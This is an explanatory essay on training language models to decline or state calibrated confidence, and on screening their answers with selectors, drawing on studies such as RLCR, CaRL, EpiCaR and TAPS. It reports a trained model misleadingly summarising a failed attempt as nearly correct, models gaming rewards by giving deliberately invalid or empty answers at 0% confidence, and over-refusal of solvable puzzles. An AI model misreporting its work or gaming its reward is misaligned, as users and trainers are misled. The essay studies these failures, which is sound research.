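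Training a model to be cautious doesn't always make it succeed less often. In Minesweeper, where the fallback is to stay alive without finishing the board, a model trained with *c* = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. With no reward for the fallback, it won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that a player who avoids risky moves reaches positions that are easier to finish from. A model answering a single question with a single answer doesn't get this benefit.

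### What a refusal should contain

A program can easily recognise and reward a bare "I don't know", but that answer tells the user little, including whether to try again. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the same λ = 1 model the puzzles it had declined up to 64 more times, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and wrong answers rose from about 3% to about 7%. Most of the refusals were therefore on puzzles the model could solve on another attempt. On a question the model reliably gets wrong, asking again only gives it more chances to answer wrongly, and the user needs to consult another source.

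A useful refusal would say what the model lacks and suggest another way to get the answer. For the DEEPSEEK question, the model could explain that it receives the word in chunks and can't count its letters reliably, and suggest spelling it out or running a one-line program. For a birthday, it could say that it has no record of the date and name a place that might, such as the person's own website. The question could also go to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle first to their most cautious usable model (λ = 10), then to progressively less cautious ones until one answered. This produced 88.1% correct answers with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

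Arora and colleagues' models wrote down reasons before declining, although the reward didn't require them. On a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might need theorems it wasn't recalling. On another, it noted a discrepancy in its derivation. But these remarks are in the reasoning, and the final answer is only "I don't know", so a user who sees just the answer doesn't learn the reasons. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) goes further by using reinforcement learning to train for both declining and what its subtitle calls "post-refusal clarification".

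CaRL puts partial progress in the reply itself, and its showcase example shows how this can mislead users. The task was to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. The trained model declined, reported that no valid expression had resulted in 151, and wrote that its closest attempt "nearly reached the target". The attempt shown in its summary came to 89, and the answer key contains a solution. Declining was still better than the untrained model's false "final correct expression", but a user who read the summary might wrongly conclude that the puzzle was nearly solved or had no solution.

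CaRL gives a misleading summary the same reward as an accurate one, because it recognises a refusal by its stock phrase and scores it 0 whatever comes next. In Countdown, a program could check the summary by evaluating the closest expression and comparing it with the target. A statement such as "this needs a theorem I can't recall" is much harder to check, and a reward model that judged it by how it reads would again reward convincing text, which declining was supposed to avoid.

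## The case for an answer with a stated probability

A model that declines to answer withholds its best guess, and its trainers decide for every user how probable an answer must be before the model gives it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having found the cause of a software fault. A programmer who can test the suggestion in a minute might lose a tenth as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one. Testing is then worthwhile above a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, so the programmer should hear the suggestion. An engineer who would have to shut down a hospital's records system to test it might lose nine times as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one, so testing is worthwhile only above 90%. If the model answers "possibly the cache (30%)", both can make the right choice, but a model trained to decline below 50% would give them no information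 to use.

Arora and colleagues' models partly meet this complaint by letting the user choose among several levels of caution. But the user has to choose before seeing the reply, and can't tell from a refusal whether the model's answer had a 5% or a 45% chance of being right. People who favour stated probabilities want the model to always give its best answer, with an honest estimate of the chance that it is right. On a question the model reliably gets wrong, that estimate should be close to zero.

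### Teaching GPT-3 to say how sure it is

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans showed a language model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers in ordinary language, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Earlier work mostly took confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text. These probabilities partly measure uncertainty about wording, because a model can be sure of a claim and still give a low probability to each of the many ways to phrase it.

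Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow each answer with a confidence level. Asked for 952 − 55, for example, it might answer "897" and add "61%". To produce the labels, they divided arithmetic into narrow types of question, had GPT-3 answer 100 of each type, and labelled every answer with the share of that type it got right. If it got 21 of 100 right, they labelled all 100 answers 21%, including the 21 correct ones. They acknowledge that this is crude. The method could assign low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100 because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

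Trainers who have measured pass rates can label each question with its own probability. A label of exactly 0% would be too confident for a question the model missed on all sixteen attempts. If every pass rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after those misses is 1/18, or about 6%.

GPT-3 was trained to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction questions, then tested on other kinds of question. On questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its Brier score was 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, its score was 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153. GPT-3 was also underconfident on the questions with several acceptable answers, where its median accuracy was 65%, up from 21% on the training questions.

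Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a suitable scoring rule would be more principled, but supervised fine-tuning was easier with OpenAI's tools.

### A reward for being right and knowing it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of where it might have gone wrong, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

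*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

This is the binary reward minus the Brier score of that one answer:

| | Stated 0% | Stated 50% | Stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*) × (−*q*²) = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is never above zero. The average reward is therefore highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. On a question the model reliably gets wrong, *p* is zero and the reward is −*q*². The model gets 0 if it gives its wrong answer with 0% confidence, −0.49 at 70% and −1 at 100%.

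Scoring the model's stated confidence gives it something to learn from even when every attempt is wrong, as long as its confidence varies between attempts. Damani and colleagues use GRPO but leave out the division by the standard deviation, so an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. Suppose all eight attempts at the DEEPSEEK question are wrong, four with 90% confidence and four with 20%. The attempts at 90% get a reward of −0.81 and an advantage of −0.385, while those at 20% get a reward of −0.04 and an advantage of +0.385. With the binary reward, every attempt would have an advantage of zero, and the same is true of a ternary reward unless the model declined to answer in some attempts.

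As with CaRL's rewritten refusals, the effects of training on the plausible but wrong reasoning largely cancel out, so training mainly affects the claim of certainty at the end.

The reward also encourages the model to recognise which questions it gets wrong. If it always gets the same three of ten similar-looking questions right and misses the other seven, stating 30% on all ten earns 0.09 per question, while stating 100% on the three and 0% on the seven earns 0.30. A model that can't tell them apart will state 30% on all ten.

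### Little reward for the first successes

Because an honest model earns *p*² on average, improving on its worst questions hardly pays:

| Improvement in the chance of being right | Gain under binary reward | Gain under RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.0525 |
| 95% to 100% | 0.05 | 0.0975 |

The same weakness appears in single attempts. If all attempts state the same confidence *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one. At 50% confidence the difference is 1, the same as under the binary reward. At 5% it is 0.1, and at 0% it is zero. A model that has learned to state 0% on a question therefore gets no reward when it happens to give the right answer. Standard GRPO would partly offset this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference unless it is exactly zero.

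Damani and colleagues' proof also covers rewards that give the correctness term a larger weight λ. The average reward of an honest model is then (λ − 1)*p* + *p*². With λ = 2, raising *p* from 0% to 5% increases the average reward by 0.0525, and the best report is still *q* = *p*. Their experiments use λ = 1, the smallest weight for which the proof holds. A trainer who wants the model to keep working on hard questions could raise λ, but calibration would then make up less of the reward.

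### Why the scoring rule has to be bounded

The Brier score is one of many *proper scoring rules*, which are rules under which an honest probability gets the best expected score. Another is the logarithmic score. In this reward it would add ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so an honest model would earn on average

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

| Chance of being right | Average reward with the Brier score | Average reward with the logarithmic score |
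|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Suppose a model receives one point for a correct answer plus a logarithmic score for its stated probability. If its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model scores higher on average by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. This happens because the logarithmic penalty for uncertainty can outweigh the point for being right. Since that penalty has no upper limit, no fixed weight on correctness removes the problem entirely. A bounded rule like the Brier score avoids it if the weight on correctness is large enough.

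Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. When trained with the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't fall back on invalid answers, and it was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the one trained with the Brier score.

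Removing the correctness term altogether also caused a collapse. Rewarded only for calibration across everything it wrote, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the training questions and one from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and everyday knowledge.

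| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the binary reward got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, which means its stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every question. RLCR removed most of that overconfidence but lowered accuracy by about one point.

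Much of the improvement comes from learning the overall success rate. A model that got 62.1% right and stated 62.1% on every question would have a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. With an AUROC of 0.69, RLCR's stated probabilities are useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still gives many wrong answers with high confidence.

In mathematics, RLCR cut calibration error to 0.10, from 0.26 with the binary reward, and accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% with RLCR, 72.9% with the binary reward). The separate confidence model ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On other subjects, the mathematics-trained RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.25, about half that of the binary-reward model, but was right slightly less often (50.9% of the time, compared with 52.5%). Results also depend on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B,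 RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

The reward affects calibration more than the written analysis of doubts does. Asking the binary-reward model to write such an analysis reduced its HotpotQA calibration error only to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for declining. When they told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. They argue that a reward for declining teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold. That describes the reward fairly, but the comparison favours RLCR because the model rewarded for declining had not been trained to state a probability.

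Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person at 50% each, at least one of those probabilities is too high. Damani and colleagues added up the confidence their model gave to the different answers it produced for one question. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often above it on unfamiliar material, though less so than after binary training. This check can expose errors when the model's wrong answers vary, but not when it repeats the same wrong answer, because then there is only one answer to count.

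### Keeping failed attempts as examples of "no"

Yeom and colleagues teach confidence with supervised fine-tuning. Their method, EpiCaR, samples several attempts at each question. A correct attempt becomes two training examples. One teaches the model to write the solution. The other, a self-grading example, shows the solution, asks whether it is correct and gives the answer "yes". A wrong attempt becomes only a self-grading example, with the answer "no". They fine-tune the model on all these examples and run the whole process three times.

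A question the model misses in all ten attempts therefore provides ten "no" examples, whereas in STaR without rationalization it would provide none. EpiCaR's self-grading loss is a logarithmic score, but it doesn't create RLCR's incentive to answer badly on purpose, because the attempts are already written and only correct ones become solutions to imitate. It is unclear whether wrong attempts are fully excluded from reasoning training. The paper says they are, but its formula adds up the loss on every token in the sequence, which, taken literally, would also train the model to write the flawed reasoning before each "no".

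Yeom and colleagues compared EpiCaR with STaR on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Calibration error before training | After STaR | After EpiCaR | AUROC before training | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
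| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

They write that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost", but in their figures the cost is large for only one of the six models. Calibration error nearly tripled in Qwen-3-4B. It changed by less than 0.03 in the other five models, and in three of those it fell slightly. STaR also raised AUROC in four of the six.

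The paper's STaR baseline apparently didn't use rationalization, the step in which a model is given the right answer as a hint and writes reasons for it. The paper describes the baseline as keeping only the attempts that reached the right answer, and mentions rationalization only in a general account of STaR. The comparison therefore doesn't show how training on reasons written from a known answer affects a model's confidence.

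EpiCaR's clearest success is in ranking, where it had the highest AUROC for all six models. It was also more accurate than STaR for five of them. Its effect on calibration error was mixed. The error fell a lot for Llama-3-3B, but that model got only 8.6% of the problems right. Its Brier score after EpiCaR was 0.097, which is worse than the 0.078 it would have scored by stating 8.6% on every problem.

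EpiCaR didn't help the 1B model much. Accuracy stayed at 3.3%, and calibration error rose to 0.871, which implies an average confidence of about 90%. Yeom and colleagues suggest that the model produced too few correct solutions to learn what distinguishes them from wrong ones. That could explain a failure to rank correct answers above wrong ones, but not such high confidence. If the model did about as badly on the training problems, nearly all its self-grading examples were labeled "no", and it should at least have learned to give low confidence.

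Faulty labels can do a lot of damage in this method. Yeom and colleagues normally force each attempt to end with a properly formatted answer. Without that step, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 14.5% to 2.6%. They attribute the drop to sound solutions being labeled "no" because of formatting mistakes. A wrong answer key would also label correct answers "no", training the model to have less confidence in them.

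### What a 3% guess is worth

An answer that is almost certainly wrong can still be useful when it is quick to check. Someone trying to factor a large number can test a suggested factor in a moment, and will gladly try thirty to find one that works. A birthday guess with a 3% chance of being right is no use for filling in a form, even though it is about eleven times as likely to be right as a random date.

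If an answer has no chance of being right, it is useful only for what it rules out, and how useful that is depends on the number of alternatives. A model that answers "No" to a yes/no question and correctly gives that answer a 0% chance has in effect answered "Yes". RLCR rewards the model for switching, since "Yes" at 100% earns 1 point and "No" at 0% earns none. Ruling out one of four options leaves three, while ruling out one of 365 possible birthdays leaves 364. In the birthday case, the user would be better off with "I don't know" and a suggestion of where to look.

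A more serious objection is that people may believe the answer and overlook the warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) used the correct answers to place hedges on only the turns where the AI was wrong. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns, which had no hedge, barely changed. Well-placed hedges therefore do influence people, but people still accepted about a third of the errors, and a refusal would have given them no error to accept.

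The benefit was less certain when the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty. The AI flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the wrong turns and 18 points on the correct ones, and neither change was statistically significant. With so few turns, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but it gives no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

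The hedges that models add without being asked are also weak evidence of whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a reader who ignored them all would discard many correct ones. Ranking answers by the strength of their wording gave an AUROC of only 0.56.

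Words are also too vague for very low probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes examples of sentences that five people rated for confidence from 0 to 100:

| Sentence | Range of ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that the founding year … is 1853" | 85–95 | 90 |
| A plain statement of where two people met | 70–85 | 78 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" | 45–65 | 55 |
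| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year" | 25–45 | 35 |

In these few examples, a model that says "it might have been" about a date it has almost no chance of knowing sounds to these readers about as reliable as a coin toss. Saying "3%" leaves much less room for that mistake. But any later preference training could push the number up, because reward models favour high stated confidence.

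### How OpenAI ranks the possible replies

Developers have to choose a default for products that serve people with very different needs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the outcomes in its version of 27 October 2025:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

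On a question the model is certain to get wrong, this ranking favours declining. On other questions, the best choice depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −1. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, hedging beats declining when 0.8*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 38%. The model should therefore decline below 38%, hedge between 38% and 71%, and answer confidently above 71%.

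Under RLCR, a refusal scores 0 if it counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, the same as a wrong guess at 0%. A guess stated with 3% confidence that is right 3% of the time scores 0.0009 on average. RLCR therefore ranks that guess very slightly above refusing, whereas the values above rank it well below.

One example in OpenAI's document is less strict than the ranking, and another is very strict. On a competition mathematics problem, a flawed solution that names the doubtful assumption counts as having "minor issues", and so does a reply that tries two approaches and admits failure. A confident wrong solution is a violation, as is "This question is too hard for me." But when a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a long code that a program computes from the word), the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even with "I believe" in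 front of it. A made-up hash is useless to the user, whereas the flawed solution at least identifies a specific step to check.

The document also tells models to express doubt in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This makes replies easier to read but brings back the vagueness that a stated probability was meant to remove. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes mention no change to the ranking or the advice on percentages.

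A developer can train a model to produce a probability without showing it in every reply. The product could show an answer with "I think" when the probability is above one cut-off, show a refusal when it is below another, and give the number to anyone who asks. The programmer with the software fault could then ask for the suggestion that has a 30% chance of being right, while the hospital engineer would see only the refusal.

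## The case for leaving the model alone and screening its answers

A model trained to decline, or to state a probability, has to both find an answer and judge whether it is good enough to show. Advocates of screening would split these jobs between the model, which always gives its best answer, and a selector, which shows the user either that answer or "I don't know". In the example of the software fault, the programmer and the hospital engineer could use the same model with different selectors. The programmer's selector would show any suggestion with more than a 9% chance of being right, and the engineer's would show only those above 90%.

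A developer can quickly change how often the selector withholds answers, whereas changing how often a trained model declines usually means training it again. Screening also preserves the withheld answers, so the developer can check how many were right, but a model that has learned to say "I don't know" leaves no record of what it would have answered. The developer can also replace the selector with a better one without changing the model.

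Screening avoids the harm that training can do on questions a model reliably gets wrong. Because screening leaves the model unchanged, it can't teach the model to copy facts it hasn't learned or to decline every question. It also doesn't reward fluent defences of wrong answers, as long as nobody later uses the selector's scores as a training reward.

### From a score to a threshold

A selector starts with a score for each answer. The one that takes the least compute is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Another, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its answer is true, much as Yeom and colleagues did. For semantic entropy, the developer groups about ten sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample therefore still gets a perfect score. A developer can also train a second model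 to tell right answers from wrong ones, or fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the first model's internal activity.

These scores needn't be honest probabilities. The developer scores a few hundred answers to held-out questions, which played no part in training, checks the answers against the key, and fits a curve that converts each score into a chance of being right. The last step is to choose a threshold. Here are ten answers with their converted scores:

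| Score | Answer | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Right | Shown | Shown |
| 0.94 | Right | Shown | Shown |
| 0.91 | Wrong | Shown | Shown |
| 0.88 | Right | Shown | Shown |
| 0.80 | Right | Shown | Shown |
| 0.71 | Right | Shown | Withheld |
| 0.62 | Wrong | Shown | Withheld |
| 0.55 | Right | Shown | Withheld |
| 0.40 | Wrong | Withheld | Withheld |
| 0.20 | Wrong | Withheld | Withheld |

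If a right answer earns 1 point, the lower threshold is better when an error costs 1 point and the higher one when it costs 3:

| | No selector | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Risk | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Points if an error costs 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Points if an error costs 3 | −6 | 0 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.90, which suits a penalty of 9, this selector shows two right answers and the wrong one at 0.91. Risk rises to 33% and the total is 2 − 9 = −7, so the user would be better off with no answers.

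### Training and screening the same model

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tested both retraining and screening on Qwen3-14B, an open model, using short factual questions. For a required confidence *t*, a right answer scored 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and declining 0, so answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above *t*. Four variants of reinforcement learning trained the model on scores of this kind. For screening, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, called the selector, was trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether each was right. A simpler filter used P(True), the original model's estimate of the probability that its answer was right, with a fitted curve.

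They repeated each training run with three random seeds. The tests used two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, that the reinforcement learning hadn't included, and two question sets: new TriviaQA questions and NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google. The table averages over thresholds and seeds:

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
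| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.14 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.28 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.01 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.02 |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.02 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.03 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.04 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.01 |
| Declining everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the trained selector showed 50% more answers than the filter, with a lower error rate. At the 0.65 threshold, both showed about 40% of answers, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At 0.85, the filter showed two answers out of 2,000, while the selector showed 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong. Refitting the filter's curve with the same 8,000 labelled answers made almost no difference, so the extra labels alone don't explain the gain.

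The reinforcement-learning results are inconclusive. For example, tying the penalty to the requested threshold raised the score on average but lowered it in one of the three runs. The results are unclear partly because, when every attempt in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. Each run also used only 504 questions and replies of at most 32 tokens, so this was a weak test of reinforcement learning.

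On NQ-Open, no method beat declining everything. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were too high. At the 0.85 threshold, 33.8% of the answers it showed were wrong, and answering beats declining only if that figure is below 15%. Terven and colleagues had fitted the curve on TriviaQA. Refitting it might have helped, but they didn't do so.

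Grading was also unreliable because a program counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed form of the correct one. In an audit of 150 replies, ChatGPT proposed labels and one person reviewed them. Of the 62 replies that the program had marked wrong, 40 were right. The audit deliberately mixed different kinds of reply, so that share doesn't apply to the whole test. Correcting the labels barely changed the selector's lead over the filter on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it brought the selector's score to −0.004, which can't be distinguished from the zero it would get by declining every question. But the selector had trained on uncorrected labels, so it may have learned to withhold right answers with unexpected wording.

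### Better answers or better refusals

Wei and colleagues' ternary reward, TruthRL, produces fewer errors than a selector on the same starting model. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why. They set the selector's threshold to match TruthRL's coverage, because a model that answers 5% of questions can easily look more reliable than one that answers 80%.

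At equal coverage, a method can reduce errors in only two ways: by giving better answers or by withholding more of the bad ones. TruthRL answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions when the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B. Per 1,000 questions, the results work out as follows:

| | Selector using semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's wrong answers | 398 | 398 |
| Questions withheld or declined | 273 | 273 |
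| Of these, wrong in the starting model | 237 | 235 |
| Errors removed by better answers (net) | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers shown | 161 | 118 |
| Risk among the 727 shown | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL's advantage over the selector came from giving better answers, not from choosing better which ones to withhold. Across three models and three question sets, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the selector withheld.

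Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and left refusals to a selector. They call this TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". It doesn't leave the model alone in the strict sense, but no part of the training teaches it to decline. They compared it with TruthRL, with R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say when it is unsure, and with UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the reward for declining during training. The table shows average risk at matched coverage, using a probe as the selector:

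| Compared with | That method's risk | Untrained model with selector | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, 0 for declining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Screening the answers of a model with no further training beat two of the three methods but lost to TruthRL by 4.5 points. Accuracy training closed that gap. TAPS was ahead of three versions of TruthRL, each with a different reward for declining to answer, by 1.5 points on average, and had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole lead came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three models tested. On the other two, TAPS was 0.3 points behind.

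The evidence on control favours screening more clearly. Changing TruthRL's reward for declining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings, whereas a selector can produce any coverage from the same model. Trained models aren't always this hard to adjust. Wei and colleagues more than doubled the share of refusals over the same range of rewards, and Arora and colleagues' models adjust their caution when told to. Adding a selector to TruthRL can withhold more answers but can't recover any that the model never gave.

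Replacing the model still requires some work on the selector. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe stayed informative because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model. Accuracy training gives no signal on questions that every attempt gets wrong, so TAPS depends entirely on the selector for them.

### A guarantee on the error rate

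A threshold that gave 5% errors on held-out questions may give 8% in use, because the held-out sample happened to be easy. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this by adding a margin:

1. The developer chooses a maximum error rate α, a small probability δ of exceeding it, and a list of *K* possible thresholds.
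2. For each threshold, the developer counts the held-out answers it would show, *n*, and how many of them are wrong.
3. A formula gives an upper limit on the true error rate. The simpler of their two is (wrong answers)/*n* + √(ln(*K*/δ)/(2*n*)).
4. The developer takes the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is no higher than α. If there is none, the method reports that it can't certify the target.

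The other formula, the Clopper–Pearson limit, uses exact binomial probabilities and needs far less data. Suppose α and δ are both 5%, there is one candidate threshold, and every answer that passes it is correct. The exact limit needs 59 such answers to certify the threshold, while the simpler one needs 600. With 20 candidates, the exact limit needs 117.

The chosen threshold then keeps the error rate among shown answers at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes exchangeability, which here means that future questions come from the same source as the held-out ones and the model and its settings stay the same. Moving a selector from TriviaQA to NQ-Open violates that assumption. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so the system can still meet a 5% target if answers to letter-counting questions make up 4% of those shown and are all wrong.

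Strict error targets are hard to meet without withholding many answers. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, the simpler formula gave no threshold for six of the seven models in any of 100 random splits of the data. The exact limit gave one for Qwen2.5-7B in 96 of the splits, and the system then showed 39% of the model's answers, 3.7% of which were wrong. With a 10% target, it showed 83%. Without a selector, 12.5% of the model's answers were wrong.

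The experiments don't quite follow the theorem, because they try every observed score as a threshold without dividing δ among them. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, only 14 splits produced a threshold at the 5% target, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. The grading also looks lenient. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if a program rated it similar enough to the reference. They found a 12.5% error rate for Qwen2.5-7B, while the same model had an error rate of about 40% in the TAPS experiments. The set-ups differ, but the guarantee can cover only the errors that the grader catches.

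### Asking twice

A cheaper test needs neither a score nor held-out data. In *Second Guess* (2026), Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal put each multiple-choice question to a model twice, the second time with "I don't know" added at a random place among the options. If the model's choice changes in any way, the system withholds the answer. They tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four sets, for a total of 1,600 answers:

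| First answer | Same answer again (shown) | Another option | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (956) | 807 | 138 | 11 |
| Wrong (644) | 322 | 301 | 21 |

The test removed half of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, so risk fell from 40% to 29%. The models hardly ever chose "I don't know", so the test works mainly because they switch between the other options more often when they are wrong. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't compare it with asking twice without "I don't know" as an option, so that option may not be needed.

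The 322 wrong answers that didn't change matter most here. A model guessing among four options would repeat its answer about a quarter of the time, so some of these matches are luck. But many are probably same-answer errors, which this test would not catch however often the user asked. The models answered without writing any reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

### The model still can't count the Ds

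Screening doesn't improve the model's own reasoning. The model would still count two Ds in DEEPSEEK, and could make the same mistake in the middle of a longer task, where no selector checks the intermediate steps. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without the selector.

Advocates of screening can reply that a developer can screen a model's answers and still teach the model. In the TAPS experiments, accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with screening alone. The developer can also use the withheld answers as a list of what to teach next.

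### Tasks with many steps

Screening is less suited to tasks where a model has to act. Arora and colleagues argue that estimating uncertainty isn't enough in such tasks, because the model also has to carry out the fallback, such as restoring a database to an earlier state. Minesweeper has no single answer to score, and every move changes what the player knows and how risky the next move is. One model, trained only to win, hit mines much more often in the second half of the game, when winning had become less likely and a safe move earned nothing. A selector could block a risky move, but the system would still need a way to choose a safe one.

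A model's confidence in each step is also a poor guide to whether it will complete the whole task correctly, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each is right 97% of the time. If errors are independent, 54% of attempts contain no error. If the same 3% of attempts get every step wrong, 97% contain no error, and if no attempt has more than one error, 40% contain none. A model that states 97% confidence at every step is calibrated in all three cases. Predicting failure accurately also doesn't ensure that intervening will help, according to *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026).

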